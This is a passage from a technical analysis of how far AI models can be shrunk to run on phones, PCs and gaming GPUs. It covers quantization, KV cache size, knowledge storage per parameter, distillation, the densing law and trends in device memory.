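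Tests that need only short answers can miss much of the damage from using fewer bits per weight. In PrismML's tests, the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 93.4 percent for the original Qwen3.6-27B to 88.9 for the conventional 2-bit version, while the score on the 2026 AIME, a math competition, fell from 93.3 to 57.5.

Quantized models also tend to produce longer outputs. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B used 25 to 292 percent more reasoning tokens at 3 bits than at 16 bits, depending on the method. Even at 4 bits, one benchmark took slightly longer to run than at 16 bits because the extra tokens outweighed the gain in speed.

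Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that models with weights rounded to 2 bits often repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, sometimes after they have already found the right answer. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B solved 17.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Adding a program that detects loops and then accepts an earlier answer or hands the problem to the 16-bit model raised this to 74.2 percent. Handing problems over works in a data center, but a device would have to store the 16-bit model as well, which defeats the purpose of quantizing.

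### Why the savings run out

Going from 16 to 4.25 bits per weight shrinks a model 3.8-fold. Going from there to a ternary format at 1.71 bits would shrink it another 2.5-fold. These reductions can't continue for long, since even a format with one bit per weight would save only about another third.

In 2024, the largest open models came with 16-bit weights, while people with PCs commonly ran small models at 4 bits, so devices used a quarter as many bits per weight. They have since lost this advantage, because Kimi K3 also comes in 4-bit form, which still takes 1.56 TB. If a better method lets everyone use 2 bits, frontier and device models will both halve in size. A gaming card can then hold twice as many parameters, but a frontier developer can also double its model's parameter count in the same memory.

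Suppose only models on devices benefit from ternary weights. If memory needs shrink tenfold a year, the lag formula in the first section gives a one-time gain from a 2.5-fold saving, with a given ability reaching a device a little under five months earlier.

Even with ternary weights, K3 itself would not fit on a gaming card. At 1.71 bits per weight, it would need about 600 GB, or 19 times the memory of an RTX 5090. The smaller Kimi K2 Thinking is also far too big. One version in ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* takes 417 GB at roughly 3.2 bits per weight.

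### How much knowledge a weight can hold

The amount a model knows also limits how far its memory needs can be reduced. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the details were random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits, and storing all the details of one person takes about 48. The details of 20 million people came to about a billion bits.

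Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after training on each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used less than a tenth of their parameters per token, but dense models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on the knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

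This suggests that storing a given number of facts takes a minimum amount of memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, or 256 billion bits, so no model on the card can store more than 256 billion bits of unrelated facts. At 4.25 bits per weight, the card holds 60 billion weights, which can store about 120 billion bits of facts if each weight stores 2 bits. Perfect packing would about double that. If each weight stores 3.6 bits, a later estimate that Li cites, the same weights would store 217 billion bits, and perfect packing would add only about 18%.

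K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could store 4.3 trillion bits of facts, after allowing for the lower capacity of mixture-of-experts models. Storing them would take at least 540 GB in any format. K3 probably holds less, since many facts appear too rarely in its training text for the model to reach full capacity.

The floor is less strict than it looks from these numbers. Real facts are partly predictable (most people work in the country where they were born), so they take less space than random ones. A device can also look facts up rather than store them. The floor is for storing facts, and reasoning may need far fewer bits. PrismML's results partly support this. Its ternary 27-billion-parameter model lost 1.9 points in mathematics but 6.2 in knowledge and reasoning. However, it lost about as much in using tools and following instructions, which depend less on stored facts. So far, small models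 do not seem to have learned to store rare facts more efficiently.

### The context of a small model

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each, according to Machine Herald (2026). Each head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. By the KV cache formula from the first section, each token takes

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456\ \text{bytes}$$

The model's weights take about 4.4 GB at 4.25 bits each. The cache outgrows the weights at about 30,000 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model supports, the cache reaches 19.3 GB, so the two together would nearly fill a 24 GB graphics card.

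Qwen3-8B already uses grouped-query attention, in which four attention heads share each set of keys and values. This makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be, and other designs save much more memory.

Compressed attention stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values for all heads from it. According to Moonshot AI's specifications, K3 stores 576 numbers per token in each such layer, where ordinary attention with the same 96 heads would need at least 24,576. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers use compressed attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size table for each head and updates it with every new token. These tables take about 0.2 GB in total at 16 bits per number. With ordinary attention in every layer, K3's cache would be about 165 times as large and reach 4.8 TB at a million tokens, three times the size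 of the weights.

A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers combine linear attention with some layers that can access each earlier token. Qwen3.6-27B also does this, and only 16 of its 64 layers have a cache that grows with the text. It needs about 66 kilobytes per token, less than half as much as Qwen3-8B, although it has more than three times as many parameters. Storing the cache in 4 bits reduces this to about 16 kilobytes, with almost no loss according to PrismML.

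### Agents that outgrow the device

An agent fills its context quickly because every file it opens and every command it runs adds text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B could not get valid scores on a benchmark of tool use because the text exceeded the test's limit of 40,960 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. If each of 200 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the cache grows by 29.5 GB with Qwen3-8B's attention, but by 3.3 GB with Qwen3.6-27B's attention and a 4-bit cache.

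A model whose weights fit on a device can therefore still run out of memory partway through a task. PrismML calculates that the conventional 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B needs 19.2 GB with a context of 4,000 tokens and 25.6 GB with 100,000. A 24 GB card would run out of memory before the context reached 100,000 tokens, unless its owner also compressed the cache, which reduces the total to about 21 GB.

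Phones have even less room. The 1-bit version of the same model takes 3.9 GB, and PrismML puts the limit for one app on an iPhone at about 6 GB. If working space takes 1.3 GB, as on larger machines, 0.8 GB remains for the cache, enough for about 12,000 tokens at 16 bits or 49,000 at 4 bits.

Quantizing the weights too far can increase total memory use. With a rounding method called AWQ, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 22,300 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem at 4 bits and 30,900 at 3 bits. The model has the same attention layout as Qwen3-8B, so the extra tokens take 1.3 GB of cache, while dropping one bit per weight saves only 0.5 GB. With GPTQ, another rounding method, the increase was only about 1,000 tokens.

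Agents can also discard or condense old text. When Kimi K2 Thinking exceeds its limit of 256,000 tokens, Moonshot AI's test software hides all earlier tool results from the model. On a web-search benchmark, K3 scored 91.2 percent when the software condensed the context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 percent with the full million tokens, so condensing did not lower the score there. But 300,000 tokens is still far more than the phone in this example can hold, and an agent that has to condense its context every 12,000 tokens will often lose details it needs later. A programming agent might have to reopen the same files repeatedly.

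## Distillation and the ability of small models

In PrismML's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B solved 93.3 percent of the problems in the 2026 AIME. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters released in January 2025, solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 contest. The problems differ from year to year, but a model with about a 25th of the parameters now seems at least as good at this kind of mathematics. The smaller model got its score with 16-bit weights, so the result does not depend on storing the weights in fewer bits.

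Developers bring small models to this level by training them on the outputs of stronger models, on far more text per parameter, and on tasks with checkable answers. Skills such as mathematics and programming now take far fewer parameters than they did a few years ago, but storing rare facts still takes about as many.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

The simplest kind of distillation needs only text from the stronger model, the "teacher". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and trained six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. These "students" learned to predict each next token of R1's answers, as they would with any other text. They also learned to work in long steps and check the results, as R1 does.

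The table compares four of the students with their teacher and GPT-4o. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights at 4.25 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.8 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, 7 billion | 3.7 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 |
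| Student, 14 billion | 7.4 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 17 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 356 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The student with 32 billion parameters scored about nine tenths as high as R1 with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student would fit on an ordinary phone and solved three times as many contest problems as GPT-4o, but it scored only nine percentage points above guessing on the science questions.

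An independent test confirms that distillation made a large difference. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter student scored 20.7 percent on AIME 2024 before distillation and 52.3 percent after. Distillation also works with much smaller sets of answers. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) reports that 105,000 samples raised an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0 to 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 33.3 to 42.9 percent on GPQA Diamond.

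### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A written answer shows only the tokens the teacher chose, but the teacher also computes a probability for every token it could have written. After "The meeting is on", it might give 30 percent to "Monday", 25 percent to "Tuesday" and almost nothing to "purple". A student trained on these probabilities gets much more information from each token.

Storing a teacher model's probabilities takes a lot of space. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) ran its whole training text through a teacher with 8 billion parameters, which gives probabilities for about 131,000 possible tokens at every position. Storing only the 256 highest took about 2 kilobytes per position, so a trillion tokens of text would need about 2,000 TB.

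In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher grades every token. The student thus learns from its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers might never contain. In the version that *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests, each token gets the grade

$$A_t = \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher only 10, the logarithm is −1.6, so the grade is −1 and the student becomes less likely to write that token again.

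The researchers distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models, called students, and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems, including the 2026 AIME. The table gives average scores with and without "thinking", a separate phase of long reasoning before the answer. The fifth column shows how many problems each student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

| Student | Thinking | Before | After | Solved at least once before | Teacher |
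|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | no | 42.7 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| 1.7 billion | no | 29.4 | 44.0 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| 0.6 billion | no | 4.8 | 32.8 | 51.2 | 59.5 |
| 4 billion | yes | 53.2 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 85.7 |
| 1.7 billion | yes | 35.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 | 85.7 |
| 0.6 billion | yes | 23.8 | 29.4 | 59.1 | 85.7 |

Every student improved, but none solved as many problems in a single attempt after distillation as it had in many attempts before. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems that a student had never solved before distillation. So distillation mostly made the students reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes.

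With thinking turned on, the smaller students gained little because they failed to end their reasoning more often than before. Before distillation, the three models ended their reasoning in 46 to 65 percent of cases. Late in training, the largest student did so in 23 percent of cases and the smallest in 2 percent. Once an answer ran too long, the teacher almost never signaled that it should end. This is a particular problem on a device, where a model that keeps writing also fills its KV cache.

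### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if a program can check the results. To train R1's predecessor, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question and gave each answer a reward $r_i$, mainly for being correct. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and receive 1 point each, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

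Small models fail at hard problems more often, so they benefit less from this kind of training. DeepSeek first tried it on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and an MoE model with 16 billion, and saw no meaningful gains on the AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A 32-billion-parameter model improved to 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 training steps, but the distilled version of the same model reached 72.6 percent.

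Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to a model after distilling it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists versions of the 7-billion and 1.5-billion students whose scores rose this way, from 55.5 to 69.8 percent and from 28.9 to 43.1 percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues doubt gains of this kind. When they re-tested several versions of the 1.5-billion student, the improvements were no larger than the random variation in the original student's score. The AIME of 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a model's score can vary by 5 to 15 points between runs. Models with extra reinforcement learning also did noticeably worse on the 2025 contest, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older one. The scores of distilled models dropped less.

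Reinforcement learning seems more promising for a narrow task with a good automatic check. *MIT Builds a Laptop-Sized AI That Designs Analog Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes a model with about 4 billion parameters that MIT researchers trained to design analog chips. The model first learned from a large model's demonstrations and then practiced with a circuit simulator. It runs on a laptop and designs these chips almost as well as frontier models.

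### More text per parameter, and the densing law

Even without a teacher, a small model improves with training on more text. Meta trained the largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. It trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, and cleaned the text more carefully.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how much such changes achieve together. They define a model's capability density as

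$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{effective parameters}}{\text{actual parameters}}$$

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A density of 3 means that a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

To find the effective size, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct answers, and fitted the formula

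$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Models this small mostly guess on real tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve that converts loss into test scores. For any other model, they could then work backward from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the $N$ that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need.

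They applied this to 29 open models released since early 2023, using five common tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. All were base models, which have not yet been trained to work as chatbots. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the researchers' own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density at any time grew by roughly 0.7 percent a day, doubling about every 3.3 months.

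The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the parameters needed for a fixed level of ability shrink 10.8-fold per year. The first section's example used a similar rate, 10-fold per year, and gave a lag of 1.7 years for Kimi K3 on an RTX 5090. If the true doubling time were seven months, the lag would be more than three years.

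### How far to trust the doubling time

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test scores may be inflated, because some developers optimize their models for well-known tests or mix in training data that resembles the test questions. Later models have had more opportunity for this, so the trend probably looks steeper than it is. The researchers left out chatbot versions for this reason, but note that many base models now have the same problem.

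The method also depends on long extrapolations. The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens. Calculating effective sizes required extending the formula to a trillion tokens and to models many times larger. An error in the fitted exponents would change all the densities, but it would affect the growth rate less if it changed them all in proportion.

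Another weakness is that the trend line follows only the densest model at each point in time. Such a line can never fall, and it tends to rise as more models come out, even if the typical model doesn't improve. The developers of one record-holding model also designed the measure and trained the reference models on that model's data.

The law also doesn't separate the causes of rising density. Because the reference model is always trained on a trillion tokens, a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more and better training data. People with small devices benefit whatever the cause, but extra training text brings diminishing gains.

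Distillation contributed little in this sample. Of the models that developers made by distilling a larger model or pruning it (cutting out parts), only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training afterwards. The sample predates R1 and includes only base models, so it cannot show the effect of distilling long reasoning.

These objections make the 3.5-month figure uncertain, but small models have become much better. Distilled models made large gains even in independent tests. A doubling time of several months seems well supported for skills, though it may well be longer than 3.5 months.

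### Rare facts take as much room as before

Li checked whether the densing law also holds for the obscure facts in the test described earlier. If it does, a model should score as well as one with twice as many parameters released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling a model's size raises its score on that test by about 4.5 percentage points, so scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month.

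In the first version of the paper, which covered 96 open models, the score fell by 0.001 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a predicted rise of 0.0117. The two outside researchers who found the errors in Li's size estimates tried to overturn this result by comparing only models from the same developer or family, leaving out thinking versions and the models Li had used to sort the questions, and changing the scoring. The rate always stayed within 0.004 of zero.

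The revised version covers 100 models, from September 2023 to June 2026, and finds a gain of 0.13 points a month, while the densing law predicts 1.29. Over the whole period, the gain was about 4 points instead of about 42. The margin of error includes zero and extends up to 0.33 points a month. Even at that rate, capability density would double only about every 14 months.

Li also used scores that developers had published for other tests and calculated how fast they rose for models of a given size:

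| Test | Open models | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |
| Li's rare facts | 93 | +0.09 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster scores have risen. Tuning to the tests may explain part of this, and the SimpleQA trend is based on only ten models. But DeepSeek's results show the same pattern in two models of the same size. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, so both have 671 billion parameters. R1 solves 79.8 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and V3 only 39.2 percent, but their SimpleQA scores are much closer, at 30.1 and 24.9 percent. The pattern is even clearer in OpenAI's models. o1-mini solved 63.6 percent of the AIME problems and GPT-4o only 9.3 percent, but on SimpleQA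 o1-mini scored only 7.0 percent and GPT-4o 38.2 percent.

Li says this is because skills, unlike facts, can be compressed. A model that has learned to multiply can work out millions of products without storing any of them, but it has to store every founding year separately.

Li's result shows only that the densing law does not hold for rare facts, although Li presents it as a refutation of the law. None of Xiao and colleagues' five tests concentrated on rare facts. The result also does not prove that small models have reached a physical limit. Developers may prefer to fill their training data with mathematics and code. If developers repeated obscure facts more often, small models might retain more of them.

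According to Li's line, a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should score about 79 percent. A model with 60 billion parameters, about as many as an RTX 5090 can hold at 4.25 bits each, should score 52 percent, and one with 8 billion should score 39 percent. If the pattern of the past three years holds, next year's small models will score about the same.

### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to remember a fact it can look up. A program can search the web or a stored collection of documents and put the best passages into the model's context. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, which found that models are unreliable on less popular facts and that looking these facts up works where the model's recall fails.

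DeepSeek's results also show a model with poor factual memory doing almost as well as one with a much better memory when given the relevant text. On FRAMES, which tests how well models answer questions using long texts, o1-mini scored 76.9 percent and GPT-4o scored 80.5, even though GPT-4o answered more than five times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

Looking up facts takes little fast memory. An MoE model that keeps its experts on a drive has to read gigabytes for every token, whereas a search reads a few pages once per question. Five hundred gigabytes of flash storage can hold more than 80 billion words of plain text. The retrieved passages also take up space in the KV cache. Ten passages of 500 tokens each need about 0.7 GB with Qwen3-8B's attention, but less than 0.1 GB with Qwen3.6-27B's attention and a 4-bit cache.

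Still, the model has to detect when it needs to look something up. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years, often when they could have answered "I don't know". For capital cities, the figure was below 1 percent. If a program searches before every answer, the model doesn't have to detect when a search is needed.

Retrieval can probably supply most facts that a question names, but only some of the background knowledge that experts use without noticing. A doctor who knows of a rare disease may recognize it from two odd symptoms, while a model that has never stored the disease has to search for the symptoms and may settle on a common illness instead. Long projects involve many such situations.

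### Teachers, restrictions and limits

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better small model. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral's small models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 in the main phase of training, although the newer Medium 3.1 was the better teacher in the later phase. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites other studies in which students did worse when the gap between student and teacher was too large. In one narrow task, extracting information from biomedical texts, a student did better than its teacher.

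But a model must first develop new abilities before small models can learn them from it, and DeepSeek expects this will still take large models and large-scale reinforcement learning. If the leading companies stopped others from learning from their models, small models could still learn from open-weight ones such as K3, which nobody can withdraw. The open models of 2025 were less than a year behind the closed ones, so a complete cutoff might delay small models by about that long. The delay would be longer if open models depend on learning from closed ones.

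The evidence on whether they do is weak. Models from different companies almost never give the same wrong answer to a question about a rare fact. But Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to about a third of the 22 questions they both got wrong. Li thinks this deserves a closer look but considers 22 questions too few to rule out an innocent explanation.

A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's probabilities and reasoning text, because a student model learns less from final answers alone. Limiting the number of answers would be difficult, since distillation needs so few. If each of R1's 800,000 samples had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at K3's price. At the same length and price, the 105,000 samples in *Thinking with DistilQwen* would cost about $8,000. Spending of that size does not stand out among business customers,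 and a buyer can spread it over many accounts. Researchers have also developed ways to detect distillation by examining the finished student model, but its weights may already be public by then.

Small models may also be approaching a limit. In the loss formula above, more training text shrinks only the second term, so a model's loss cannot fall below $aN^{-\alpha}$, which depends on its size. Better data and designs can lower that limit, but nobody knows by how much. If the densing law held for three years after K3's release, a model with 2.2 billion parameters would match K3 in mid-2029, but it could store only about a thousandth as many facts as K3's weights can hold. No comparable calculation exists for skills.

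The smallest models show the clearest signs of a limit. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 92 percent of its teacher's score without thinking, while the 0.6-billion one reached 55 percent. Among R1's students, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 27 points on the AIME, and going from 14 to 32 billion added only 3. Progress will therefore probably slow on phones before it does on gaming cards.

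## How much memory phones, laptops and gaming GPUs have

The average new phone of 2026 has 8.5 GB of memory. Among users of Steam, the biggest online store for PC games, the most common amount of RAM is 16 GB and the most common amount of VRAM is 8 GB. The memory of typical devices has grown by less than 15 percent a year over the past decade, and high DRAM prices are now limiting further increases. Desktops with 128 GB or more of unified memory are available, but few people own one.

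### Phones

The average phone had about 2.4 GB of memory in 2016, according to Evertiq's *Average memory content for smartphones to grow 33.4% annually* (2017), which reports figures from the market research firm TrendForce. Growth from 2.4 GB to 8.5 GB works out to 13.5 percent a year. Growth was fastest at the start. TrendForce expected the average to rise by a third in 2017, to 3.2 GB, and growth since then has averaged about 11.5 percent a year. TrendForce projects 10 percent for 2026.

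Memory was expensive in 2017 too. TrendForce lowered its initial forecast of 3.7 GB for that year because phone memory prices had risen sharply. The higher prices slowed growth but did not stop it.

Memory in individual price classes of phone has grown more slowly than the average. Evertiq (2017) reported that high-end phones were expected to have 6 GB or more in 2017 and mid-range ones 3 to 4 GB. In 2026 high-end phones usually have 12 GB and mid-range ones 8 GB, so memory has grown about 8 percent a year in high-end phones and 8 to 11 percent in mid-range ones. iPhones started with less memory, but it grew faster. The iPhone X of 2017 had 3 GB, according to figures in I-Connect007's *4Q DRAM Sales Put Exclamation Point On An Amazing Year of Growth* (2017), and the iPhone 17 Pro of 2025 has 12 GB. The most memory in any phone rose from 6 GB in 2016 to 24 GB in a few models, mostly for gaming,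 released from 2023 on.

Phone makers are now cutting back. High-end phones with 16 GB are giving way to ones with 12 GB, mid-range phones are returning to 8 GB, and entry-level phones mostly have about 4 GB. The average can still rise, because brands are also making fewer cheap phones. Suppose a brand makes 50 cheap phones with 4 GB and 50 expensive ones with 12 GB, for an average of 8 GB. The next year it makes only 30 cheap phones, and it puts 8 GB instead of 12 into ten of the expensive ones. The average is then

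$$\frac{30 \times 4 + 10 \times 8 + 40 \times 12}{80} = 8.5\ \text{GB}$$

although no phone has more memory than its predecessor and ten have less.

Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*, reports that brands are reducing their mid-range and low-end models. TrendForce writes that the average memory per phone will rise "despite" the gradual disappearance of phones with 2 and 3 GB, but their disappearance seems to be one reason for the rise. TrendForce also expects phone production to fall by 15 to 20 percent in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone slowdown expected to ease NAND Flash shortages from 2H27* (2026). If TrendForce is right about both the average and production, the phones made in 2026 will together contain 6 to 12 percent less memory than those made in 2025.

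Phones in use have less memory on average than new ones because some people delay replacing their old phones. If phone memory grew steadily between 2017 and 2025, phones made in the five years to 2026 have about 7 GB on average.

### Laptops and desktops

The best regular data on PCs come from a monthly survey by Valve, the company that runs Steam. Valve asks a sample of users for permission to record their hardware (Valve, 2010) and publishes the results as percentages. The survey covers laptops and desktops together but only includes people who play games, so it misses most office PCs and cheap laptops, which tend to have less memory.

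In Steam's hardware survey for October 2026, 41.4 percent of machines had 16 GB of RAM and 37.1 percent had 32 GB (PC Format, *Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026). In November, the shares were 41.4 and 37.4 percent (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026). In September, almost 4 percent of machines had 64 GB and about 0.5 percent had more (TechSpot, *Steam's latest survey shows 32GB RAM overtaking 16GB*, 2026).

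The most common amount of memory among Steam users was 8 GB ten years ago and has since doubled, which is growth of 7 percent a year. This understates the change somewhat, since a large minority now has 32 GB. Memory in the best laptops has grown much faster. Apple's MacBook Pro came with at most 16 GB in 2016 and up to 128 GB from late 2023. An ordinary desktop could take 64 GB in 2016 and can now take 256 GB.

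The Steam survey's monthly changes are much less reliable than its general picture. Between August and September 2026, during a severe memory shortage, the share of machines with 32 GB jumped from 37.5 to 42.2 percent. In October it fell back to 37.1 percent. Tom's Hardware asked in *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* whether the shortage had begun to affect gamers. But the August, October and November figures are within half a point of each other, so September's sample was probably unusual. Hunt (2026), in *Steam's September hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices*, had already doubted that so many people could suddenly have bought 32 GB.

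Graphics card shares swung in the same way. The RTX 5070's share fell 2.37 percentage points in October, to 3.56 percent. If these figures were accurate, 40 percent of the cards would have disappeared from gamers' PCs within a month.

A likely cause is the mix of countries in the sample. Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, suggests that changes in the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language were behind earlier movements in the rankings. To see how this works, suppose that 60 percent of Chinese users had 32 GB and only 30 percent of everyone else did. If the Chinese share of the sample rose from 25 to 41 percent, the overall share with 32 GB would rise by 4.8 points without anyone buying memory. (These numbers are made up, but the result is about the size of September's jump.)

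### Gaming GPUs

NVIDIA's top GeForce card had 12 GB of VRAM in 2015, 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB from January 2025. That is growth of about 10 percent a year over the decade, but only 6 percent a year since 2020.

The next increase in gaming GPU memory may not come soon. New versions of the current cards with more VRAM were rumored, but Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, says these were apparently canceled and mentions a possible delay of the next generation. TechSpot has relayed leakers' claims that the next generation will not arrive until 2028. If the top card still has 32 GB in 2028, its memory will have grown by an average of less than 4 percent a year since 2020.

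Ordinary gamers have much less memory on their graphics cards. In September 2017 the most common card on Steam was the GTX 1060, which 7.7 percent of users had (GameSpot's *Steam Hardware Survey Breakdown And Analysis (September 2017)* (2017)). Its main version has 6 GB. In November 2026 the most common card was the RTX 5070, which has 12 GB, so memory on the most common card grew about 8 percent a year. But the card it overtook, the RTX 3060 from 2021, already had 12 GB, and 8 GB is the most common amount across all machines.

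The survey's VRAM figures for 2026 are puzzling. The table combines figures from HardverFokusz.hu and Krause's *Steam-Umfrage*, all given as percentages of machines.

| VRAM | December 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026, Windows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 32.7 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| 12 GB | 19.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 14.3 |
| 16 GB | 8.7 | 21.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 11.0 |

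Cards with 16 GB seem to have tripled their share in seven months and then lost a third of it in four months. Gamers can't have bought enough of them to explain the rise, because hardly any new cards came out in the first half of the year, as Krause notes, and prices were high. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, points out that the most popular card available with 16 GB ranked only about eighth in July. It had a 2.4 percent share, which includes versions with 8 GB.

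Krause looks to Macs for an explanation. They have unified memory, which Steam counts as VRAM, and 39 percent of those in the survey have 16 GB. But Macs made up only 2.3 percent of the machines. Weighting each platform's 16 GB share in July by its share of all machines gives

$$0.937 \times 11.0 + 0.040 \times 16.3 + 0.023 \times 39.3 \approx 11.9\ \text{percent}$$

which is less than half of the 25.9 percent that Steam published for all platforms together. Nor could a larger number of Macs explain the figure for 8 GB, because the combined 25.3 percent is lower than the share on Windows and also slightly lower than the share on Macs. Krause, too, calls the discrepancy unexplained.

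Lilly guesses that Steam counts shared memory as VRAM. Many laptops and handheld consoles have graphics units with no memory of their own, which borrow system RAM. Windows typically lets them borrow up to half, so a laptop with 32 GB of RAM could look as if it had a 16 GB graphics card. This would explain why the 16 GB category gained so much, but the Windows-only figures should then show the same jump, and they don't. The explanation works only if Valve processes the combined figures differently.

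The sharp reversal in November also looks like a change in counting. GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* attributes it to a probable change in how Valve sorts machines by VRAM, and Judd suspects either that or a sampling error. The true share of machines with 16 GB of VRAM is probably between the 11 percent for Windows in July and the 17 percent for all machines in November. About 2 percent have 24 GB.

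### Desktops with large unified memory

A few desktops have several times as much fast memory as any gaming card. Makers sell them largely to people who want to run AI models at home or in a small office.

| Machine | Most memory | Bandwidth | Price with that memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with AMD's Strix Halo chip | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | from about $2,000 in 2025 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $3,999 in October 2025, $4,699 from February 2026 |
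| Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | 512 GB, until March 2026 | 819 GB/s | about $9,500 in 2025 |

In 2026, NVIDIA introduced RTX Spark, a line of processors for Windows PCs. Microsoft's developer machine, which has 128 GB of memory, is one of the first to use it.

At 2025 list prices, the largest Mac Studio cost about $19 per gigabyte of memory and an RTX 5090 about $62, not counting the rest of the PC. The Mac could also hold models far too large for any gaming card. The 417 GB version of Kimi K2 Thinking fits in the Mac's 512 GB. Kimi K3 needs three times that much memory, so it would take at least four such Macs.

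In March 2026 Apple stopped offering the 512 GB Mac Studio, which left 256 GB as the maximum. The first Mac Studio, from 2022, had up to 128 GB, so the maximum quadrupled in three years and was then halved. From 2022 to the spring of 2026 it grew by an average of 19 percent a year, still faster than for phones or gaming cards.

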